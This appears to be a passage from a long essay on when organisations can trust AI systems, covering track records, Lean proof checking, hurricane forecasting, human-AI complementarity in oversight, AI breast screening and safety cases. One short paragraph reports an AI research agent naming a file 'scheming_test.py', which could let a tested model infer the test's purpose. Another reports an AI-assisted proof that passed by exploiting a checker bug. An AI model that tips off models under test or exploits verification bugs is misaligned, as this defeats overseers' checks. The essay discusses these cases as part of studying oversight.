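The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys objected to reliabilism about neural networks in a 2020 talk. He died in 2022 without publishing the argument, which Rathkopf and Heinrichs then developed. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, so he seems to recognise cubes. Then he calls a cube in one photograph a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought this mistake should shake people's confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes, although it hardly changes his accuracy.

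Humphreys's example is persuasive partly because Roger is a person. Rathkopf and Heinrichs note that people who made mistakes like his would seem to have a psychiatric disorder. It would be odd to reason that way about an image program. Parents who saw Dewey, the parenting chatbot, make absurd mistakes also lost faith in it, although users found most of its answers very useful. Some of the example's force may therefore come from people projecting human traits onto AI.

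But the answer "hippopotamus" would still matter if Roger were a machine, because one severe error can outweigh many ordinary ones, as the oncology calculation in the previous section showed. It is also a clue to how he recognises cubes. If he used their edges and corners, his wrong answers would probably be "box" or "dice". "Hippopotamus" suggests that he has been using something else, perhaps the grey background that most of the cube photographs share. In that case his accuracy may collapse when the background changes.

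A reliabilist can accept all this. An organisation can record how serious each error is, and trying new backgrounds is the kind of robustness check that Durán and Formanek recommend. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider their argument compatible with Durán and Formanek's, since theirs is about what a system's errors are like and Durán and Formanek's is about whether anyone can follow its calculations. An organisation can do without understanding the method and still insist on knowing about the worst errors. It has difficulty with strange errors that have not happened yet and would be set off by things people wouldn't think relevant.

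### A limit on strangeness

Humphreys's proposed safeguard, introduced in the previous section, was to accept only reliable systems. A system counts as reliable only if, for every possible input, its answer is no further from an accurate answer than a threshold that the relevant scientists agree on. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule that hospitals use only systems that meet this standard.

Their two objections were that no amount of testing can establish "never" and that the rule would probably exclude some strange but accurate systems. Changing "never" to "rarely" makes the limit testable. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent cases without a strange error would show that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. But the limit then becomes one more entry in the error profile, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that setting it differs from what developers already do. Accepting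 lower accuracy may be justified where a strange error would be disastrous and ordinary errors are easy to correct, but it would not be justified where both kinds of error do similar harm.

The distance measure is also hard to choose. In their example of an AI that diagnoses a brain tumour as meningitis, a measure based on symptoms might put the two illnesses close together, because both can cause headaches and confusion. But the illnesses need different treatments, so a better measure for a hospital would be the harm done by treating a patient for the wrong one.

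Even a good measure would be awkward to use on a live case, because nobody yet knows the correct answer. The hospital would have to compare the system's answer with another estimate, such as a doctor's, and reject it if the two were too far apart. This would catch some absurd answers, but it would also reject the system's answer whenever the system was right and the doctor badly wrong, which is when the hospital needs the system most.

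### Who may stop asking questions

In C. Thi Nguyen's model of trust, described in the first section, a climber who stops questioning her rope can concentrate on her hands and feet. Rathkopf and Heinrichs replied that people who decide on the use of AI may not take the same attitude.

They consider the objection that a whole society, rather than an individual such as the climber, might trust a technology. They reply that a technology could deserve a society's trust only if it deserved the trust of at least one person who makes decisions about it, and no such person may stop asking questions.

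This seems too quick, because some people in a society can do the checking for others. A nurse can reasonably read a patient's potassium level off a blood analyser without questioning it, because a laboratory technician regularly tests the machine on samples whose contents are known. The climber presumably inspected her rope before she left the ground. An unquestioning attitude can be sensible at the moment of use if someone has already checked the equipment.

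This fits Rathkopf and Heinrichs's distinction between trusting a technology and trusting the institutions around it. The distinction helps identify who has to do the questioning, but not when the technician should pass the machine. Even institutions that deserve trust need grounds for relying on a system.

### What explanations add

"Explanation" can mean a model's own account of how it reached an answer, or evidence about the mechanism, which researchers gather by examining and altering the values inside the model. The model's own account may be false, as it was for the language model that added two numbers one way and described another.

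Such an account can still contain reasons worth checking. Suppose the insurer's model refuses a claim, citing the clause that excludes slow seepage and the customer's statement that the wall has been damp since spring. A clerk can look up both. If they are there and the clause applies, the refusal is justified, even if the model reached it some other way. But the clerk learns very little from this about how the model will treat the next letter.

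Evidence about the mechanism can help predict how the model will handle the next letter. In the previous section's example, a reference code made the insurer's model refuse claims. Random testing would probably have missed the code, but a researcher might have found that it had a strong effect inside the model and warned the insurer. Rathkopf and Heinrichs, following the philosopher Cameron Buckner, hope for a general theory of the patterns that set off strange errors, which would let people anticipate those errors.

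Nobody had such a theory when they wrote in 2023. Current methods explain only parts of a model's behaviour. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate one of the main steps even for two-digit addition. For now, evidence about mechanisms is better at revealing a particular fault than at showing there are no others. London's warning applies here too, since a plausible mechanism is no substitute for testing.

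### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can judge an answer without judging whoever produced it. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small computer program, called the kernel, to check every step. The kernel applies the same checks whether a proof came from a professor or from an AI system with a poor record. A limit like Humphreys's is achievable for this one kind of output, since a sound checker rejects every invalid proof, however strange.

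The largest example so far is a Lean proof of the classification theorem for finite simple groups, produced by the company Axiom Math. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to write the complete Lean proof, which is about 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days.

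Before the Lean project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, mathematicians had relied on one another. Remmert and Waldecker discuss the roles of trust and consensus in their history of the classification, *Big mathematics*. The Lean project found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correcting, and many small slips. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and say they got around the problem by another route. The theorem was true, but the experts' explanations of why it was true had gaps.

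### What a checked proof leaves to trust

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. If someone stated this in Lean for its natural numbers, which include 0, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

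Anyone who knows Lean would spot that mistake in two lines of code, but the statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including those of most of the 26 sporadic groups. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and considered the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

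This is better evidence than it may seem, because if a definition had accidentally left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. A definition that was too broad would be harder to detect, because it would make the theorem easier to prove. Even so, experts can realistically read 5,600 lines, but not 43.1 million.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, you always end up at 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker, because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received a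 minimal example.

Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura is more hopeful, concluding that a false proof had to exploit two different bugs at once and that users should keep both checkers up to date. Both points are fair. A second checker makes an undetected error less likely, but one incident is not enough to show by how much.

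Lean's developers have since tried to prove a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude models wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker itself, but it assumes that a standard kind of set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official kernel, which checked it. Bugs could also remain in the software that turns the checker's code into a running program, so the developers made a version in another programming language so that both can check a proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

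Running the check can also require a powerful computer. The Xena post's author tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on an ordinary machine, which soon ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Someone without access to such a machine has to take another person's word that the check succeeded.

A Lean proof may also differ from the written paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems had Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does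 not correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem if the formal statement is right, but a reader who wants to learn from the written argument can't assume that the computer has checked it.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

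### Why a conference still wants authors who understand

Researchers in a field may want more than a correct proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the main reason is that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The conference exists partly so that researchers can meet and learn from each other, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions contributes little to that.

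STOC lets authors use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use. Its *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and no one may be an author on more than five. Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

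Some of these rules are more about the number of submissions than about understanding. The last two meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC lists 1,665, about twice as many as before, despite the limit of five. There might have been more without the limit.

A talk is also imperfect evidence of understanding. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and a nervous speaker may give a poor talk about a proof they understand very well. Still, a person who gives a good talk usually understands the proof. A good talk by an AI would be much weaker evidence of understanding, and the rules don't rely on the talk to establish that the proof is correct.

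An organisation may not care whether anyone understands a theorem's proof if it only wants to use the theorem, for instance to guarantee that software never crashes, but it has reason to care if it wants to train people or choose which problem to tackle next.

### Hurricane forecasts, which the weather soon scores

Nobody can verify a hurricane forecast when it comes out, but people can check it within days. The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours, predicting a storm's position and strength from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these predictions with the best reconstruction of what each storm did.

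Some storms are also harder to forecast than others, so the center measures skill as well as error. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define skill as 100 × (*e*ᵦ − *e*)/*e*ᵦ, where *e* is the forecast's error and *e*ᵦ is the error of a simple model that uses only how past storms behaved and how this one is moving. If the simple model misses by 100 miles and the forecast by 30, the skill is 70%. An easy season lowers both errors, so measuring skill gives forecasters less credit for easy storms than measuring error alone.

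The center first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. Its official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths beat nearly every model that year, but Google DeepMind's model did slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. DeepMind's model predicted paths better than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and up to 30% better than the official forecasts at five days. It roughly matched the official forecasts on storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their usual biases did best. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model can give an extra day of warning.

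The September figures include no Atlantic hurricanes. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named Atlantic storms that year, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, in October. Successive forecasts of one storm also tend to go wrong together, so hundreds of forecasts may amount to only a few dozen independent tests.

Traditional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, but this one finds patterns in thousands of past storms, and forecasters don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, who finds this uncomfortable: "we like to know *why* you're getting the right answer". His unease seems reasonable, because a storm unlike any in the past might expose a weakness that the record doesn't show. Forecasters still use the model, and its track record justifies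 that decision.

Conventional models at first predicted that the storm Isaias would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, which it did. A rule against forecasts more than a set number of miles from the conventional ones might have thrown out the best one available.

The same storm also shows how narrow a track record is. DeepMind's model forecast the strength of Isaias less accurately than the center did. A rival AI model from the European weather centre was very good at predicting storms' paths in 2025, but Lowry reports that its forecasts of their strength were worse than simple averages of past storms. Its developers found that it badly underestimated strong storms. In August 2026 they added a correction, which cut the error to about a third of its previous size when they tested it on the 2025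 season. They could find and correct this fault because they could compare the forecasts with what the storms actually did. Lowry (2026) also argues, in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, that AI models differ in quality, so one model's success is a poor reason to rely on another.

The center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. Both AI and conventional models can change their predictions sharply every few hours, but officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that changes only when the evidence does. The center knowingly gives up a little accuracy for this steadiness, and it bases its forecasts on a blend of the best models. During Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors, but its predictions at first shifted far more than the official forecast.

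### Diagnosis, where the truth may come late or never

Sometimes it becomes clear whether a diagnosis was right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a patient whose brain tumour a system has mistaken for meningitis will probably get worse until someone looks again. That may be too late to help her, but the error still belongs in the system's track record.

An institution often learns the correct answer for only some of a system's cases. Suppose a system reads 10,000 patients' scans and flags 200, and biopsies find cancer in 150 of those. The hospital knows that 75% of the flags were right. It doesn't know how many of the other 9,800 patients have cancer, because doctors won't perform biopsies on thousands of people who seem healthy. The system found every cancer if none of those patients have it, but missed a quarter of the cancers if 50 do. Some patients with missed cancers will develop symptoms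 years later and may go to another hospital, and others will die of something else first.

Some decisions can never be shown to have been right or wrong. If the patient in the previous section's oncology example has chemotherapy and dies, nobody will know whether she would have lived longer without it. The oncologist's track record has the same gap as an AI system's, and people have tolerated it partly because they can question the oncologist and understand her reasons.

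London compares these systems to medicines, which raise the same problem. A doctor can't tell whether aspirin prevented a particular patient's heart attack, but researchers can test whether it prevents heart attacks in general by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with a group that doesn't take it. A hospital can likewise let a system advise on a random half of cases and compare those patients' outcomes with the rest. A good result gives grounds for relying on the system in general, but it doesn't show whether any one diagnosis is right, and a trial of a few thousand patients can miss a rare, strange error.

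### Which ground suits which case

When every answer is easy to check, an organisation can base its trust mostly on the check. It can then use a system with a mediocre record, because bad answers waste only the time spent rejecting them, and it should focus on making sure that the check tests the right thing. Examples include software that comes with a proof of some property, and timetables, since a clerk can easily confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once.

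A track record is the best ground for trust when answers can't be checked in advance but outcomes arrive soon and for every case, as in weather forecasting. The organisation should keep a separate record for each quantity it cares about and compare each record with a simple baseline. It also needs a fallback for unusual conditions.

Where outcomes are slow, partial or unknowable, a record of results from ordinary use isn't enough. The organisation also needs trials, or experts who examine a random sample of cases in more depth than usual. Evidence about how the system works is most useful in these cases, because it may reveal faults that would not show up in outcomes for years, but it is not yet good enough to justify trust on its own. If a mistake could be disastrous and nobody would notice it in time, the organisation may have no adequate ground for relying on the system.

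Many jobs combine parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. A computer can check that the insurer's model has quoted a real clause and a real sentence from the letter, and a clerk can quickly judge whether they fit together. But the insurer may never learn whether the customer is telling the truth. The insurer's record of the model's mistakes will also be lopsided, since customers complain when the model wrongly refuses a claim but rarely when it wrongly pays one. The insurer should therefore investigate a random sample of the claims it pays, including ones that nobody has reason to doubt.

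## Dividing work and checks between people and the system

Most organisations that rely on an AI system keep people involved, either to decide some cases themselves or to check the system's answers. The system's unfamiliar errors can be an advantage here, because if people and the system fail on different cases, each can correct the other. The resulting gain is called complementarity. Researchers often find many cases where one side could have corrected the other, but real teams achieve much less of this gain than they could.

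### The best possible combination

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 3,957 questions of the kind people face when they oversee AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. At least three online raters answered each question, and their most common answer became the committee's. Committees were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Per 1,000 questions, the results were:

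| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Committee wrong | 155 | 220 | 375 |
| Total | 653 | 347 | 1,000 |

Someone who always knew which of the two answers to believe would get 780 questions right, 127 more than the AI alone. Both answers are wrong on the other 220 questions, so no way of choosing between them would help.

In practice, nobody knows which of the two to believe. Exactly one of them is right on 282 questions, and always siding with the AI gets 155 of those right. A person choosing between them must therefore pick correctly more than 55% of the time to improve on the AI. Tossing a coin would give 639 right answers in total, fewer than using the AI alone.

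If the errors had been independent, people and the AI would both have been wrong on only about 130 questions, so they find many of the same questions hard. Their errors still overlapped less than those of two models, with a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI, against 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On questions held back for testing, always choosing the better answer from a committee and one of the models would have given the right answer 78.1% to 79.1% of the time, against 74.9% when choosing between the two models. People who answer on their own therefore seem to give a better second opinion than another model does, though a more expensive one.

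Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes. If a system is already right 98% of the time, even a perfect partner can raise its accuracy by only two percentage points.

### What teams achieve

Shi and colleagues first tried rules for choosing between finished answers, such as taking the more confident one, or using the committee's answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source, probably because confidence was a poor guide to which answer was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and agreement among the raters was higher for the right answer 64% of the time,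 compared with 50% by chance.

They also tried giving raters help before they answered. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Committee accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which would reduce the 127 in the table to about 71. In another version, Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the drops. If it did, it made people less useful as a check on the model, even when it raised their overall accuracy.

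Combining answers by formula worked better in medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, gave five models, all now old, 2,133 written cases that physicians had already diagnosed online. To combine the lists of diagnoses, they scored each diagnosis 1 if it was ranked first, ½ if second, and so on, then multiplied the score by a weight for that source's accuracy on other cases. Adding one physician's list improved the results of every model, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model missed the correct diagnosis, individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of cases.

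The formula may have worked because a diagnosis has tens of thousands of possible answers. When physicians and models were both wrong, they usually named different illnesses, so the correct answer tended to get more combined support than any wrong one. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always agree. The physicians also hadn't seen the models' answers, so the models couldn't have influenced them. But no live team took part, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what clinics could expect, because the platform's editors may have left out very easy and very hard cases.

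Older experiments with people and AI working together were less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone by 0.23. The result depended on which partner was better alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

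If that is right, people will add less as systems overtake them. A trial that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?* fits this pattern. Physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial had only 50 physicians and six cases. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used systems much simpler than today's. Many of those experiments also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same studies and found that explanations from the AI were associated with better teamwork when people also learned whether they had been right, and with worse teamwork when they didn't.

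Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to benefit safely from advice of unknown quality. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model a forecaster who adjusts her own prediction after seeing an AI's. When errors are normally distributed and predictions are scored by squared error, she can guarantee an improvement only if γ < δ*h*. Here γ is the largest possible covariance between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *h* is the share of the variation in her own predictions that is noise. If δ is 0.5, γ must be below 0.1 when a fifth of that variation is noise, and below 0.3 when three fifths is.

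When their errors overlap, a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's help only if the AI is fairly good or the person is fairly bad, which is closer to an argument for replacing the person than for teamwork. Human and model errors overlapped in the forecasting data that Byun and Wilder examined. Telling the model to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

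### Why a human check can fail

One reason is that people defer to the machine. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

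We can't infer much about ordinary practice from the size of the drop, because a real product would make far fewer errors than this invented one and no patient's health depended on the answers. But the drop does show that expertise doesn't fully protect people from being misled. In another experiment, physicians were misled about as much by wrong advice that they thought came from a human expert, so the problem isn't specific to machines.

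People may also lose the skill to check. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Margondai and colleagues point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that the study didn't report how long the examinations took, and that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. The result is a reason to monitor how well people work without AI, but it isn't yet good evidence that AI erodes their skill.

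Reviewers may also miss mistakes that people rarely make. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI research agent that writes a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals and calls the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could infer the test's purpose from the name, but a reviewer might not think to check for this because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Training on human approval could make this worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

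The closest well-documented clinical case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. These were ordinary errors. Doctors, who are trained to judge the patient in front of them, could dismiss a false alert, but they had no way to notice a pattern of missing ones.

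### Comparing the arrangements

An organisation can arrange its checks in several ways, and each misses something different.

| Arrangement | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person judges the case before seeing the output | Errors the person wouldn't make | Errors both make | Staff time on every case |
| Staff take certain types of case | Errors concentrated in those types | Errors in the types left to the system | Separate records for each type |
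| The system abstains when unsure | Errors made with low confidence | Confident errors | Staff get the hardest cases |
| The system answers the same question in different words | Errors that depend on the wording | Errors it repeats every time | Computing |
| A second, unrelated model answers too | Errors only one model makes | Errors the models share | A second system |

Independent judgement is the best protection against deference, but it saves no work if staff do it for every case, and someone must still settle disagreements. Zöller and colleagues suggest asking another expert only when the first expert and the models disagree. If the questions in Shi and colleagues' table all had yes-or-no answers, this rule would send 282 of every 1,000 questions to another person and leave the 220 shared errors undetected.

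Dividing work by type saves effort if the organisation knows what people and the system each do well. In Shi and colleagues' data, people corrected many of the AI's errors about deceptive behaviour, while the AI was often right about bias and fairness where people were wrong. There is still little evidence that such a division improves results. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled set in advance which parts of a task people and the AI would each do, and the average gain in those three could easily be due to chance.

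The value of abstention depends on how well people handle the cases they receive. If Sonnet could hand over exactly the 347 questions it gets wrong, the committee would answer only 127 of them correctly. A real system also can't reliably identify its wrong answers, so it will keep some confident errors and hand over some questions it would have got right.

The last two arrangements need no staff until answers differ, so an organisation can use them on every case. However, models tend to share errors, as an earlier section showed, and comparing five answers to the same question missed many of the errors about deception that people could have corrected. These checks are better for choosing cases for closer review than for clearing the rest. Staff should still judge a random sample without seeing any output, and all the cases where a mistake would be severe.

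### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested a form of breast cancer screening that combines several of these arrangements, and the evidence for it is unusually good. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025) randomly assigned 105,934 women in south-western Sweden to that procedure or to one supported by an AI system called Transpara.

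Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but Hernström and colleagues told them to finish their own reading before turning on the marks for suspicious areas. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

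*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) then reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
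| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The evidence on missed cancers is weaker. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's preset limit was a rate 20% higher, so AI-supported screening was acceptably safe by that standard, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

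The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, although screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would do more harm than good. Higher sensitivity doesn't settle this, because detecting harmless cancers raises it too. Reassuringly, most of the extra invasive cancers were small, and the lowest grade of cancers still confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

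Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the score first, hoping that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones. But radiologists may defer to the AI and look less carefully when it has missed a cancer. In a small British study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers typically found 71% of such cancers unaided but only 39% with AI, though the test set contained unusually many AI errors. MASAI's interval cancer figures suggest that any such losses were too small to cancel the benefits.

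Radiologists also did not simply follow the system. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it flagged as extra-high risk. Recalling the other 400 or so would have raised total recalls by more than a third.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more independent arrangement. Two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sends the case to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist saw a problem. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies in which one radiologist with an AI found 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists did. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come partly from how it gave radiologists the AI's information, but the software also differed. Independent reading may therefore not always be worthwhile if it keeps useful information from radiologists.

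Results outside Sweden are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, with a third less reading. It also reports a German study of 463,094 women, in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. MASAI used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, in a country that recalls few women. It compared whole procedures and had no group that the AI screened alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

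### How to tell whether an overseer adds anything

The insurer in earlier sections would face the same question if a clerk reviewed every decision its model makes. Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the clerk corrects, and *m* the share of its correct decisions that the clerk wrongly overturns. Review changes accuracy by *ce* − *m*(1 − *e*).

The model is wrong on 2.5% of claims. A clerk who corrects 40% of those errors adds one percentage point. If the clerk also wrongly overturns 2% of the correct decisions, that takes away 1.95 points, and the insurer would be more accurate without the review. The clerk breaks even at about 1%. (As before, the insurer should also weight errors by the harm they do.)

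*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) measures the opposite case, in which AI advice changes physicians' diagnoses. It uses a similar pair of rates and subtracts one from the other to get a net benefit. For the clerk, that would give 40% − 2% = 38%, which looks excellent but doesn't account for the model making 39 correct decisions for every wrong one.

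An insurer can't tell whether a clerk is checking a model's decisions properly from how often the clerk overrules it alone. A clerk who never overrules the model may be approving everything unread, or the model may have been right every time. If clerks investigate only decisions that look doubtful, the insurer won't learn about wrong decisions that look right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites theoretical work in which supervisors never find out whether a machine is better than they are, partly because of how they choose what to verify.

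The insurer needs roughly 100 errors, the number expected in 4,000 ordinary claims, to measure *c* to within about ten percentage points. It can reach that number sooner by planting errors among the decisions that clerks review and removing them before any customer is affected. The planted errors should copy mistakes the model has made, since clerks may be worse at catching these than human mistakes. They should also be rare, because clerks who find an error in every third file will be more suspicious than usual.

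The insurer should hide the model's decisions on a random sample of claims and have clerks decide those claims alone. If the clerks get them right but approve the model's errors on similar claims, they are deferring to it. If their unaided accuracy falls from year to year, they may be losing practice. Sánchez proposes tracking both disagreements and unaided skill, though nobody has yet shown that this makes patients safer.

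Finally, the insurer should test whether the clerk and model together perform better than the better of the two alone. If review doesn't improve the results, the clerks' time may be better spent on claims about leaks that began at an unknown time, where the model makes most of its mistakes. The insurer might still keep a person in charge of every decision because the law or the public expects it, but it should then leave the review out of its estimate of how many errors will be caught.

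## Making the case to others: safety cases, standards and outside evaluators

An organisation that has tested a system and arranged its checks still has to convince people who can't examine the system themselves. For a hospital, these include its regulator, insurer and patients.

One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. AI developers have taken up the idea more recently. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. OpenAI defines a safety case as an argument, built from such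 claims, that the company has the risks of an activity under control. The argument must also state the company's assumptions, its uncertainties and the remaining risks.

### A safety case for a triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI tool in its emergency department. A nurse types in each adult's symptoms, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and the tool suggests whether the patient should see a doctor at once, within an hour or when one is free. The nurse then decides. The department sees 60,000 adults a year, of whom about 3,000 need a doctor at once. Last year nurses working without the tool put nine of those 3,000 in the slowest queue. (All these figures are invented.)

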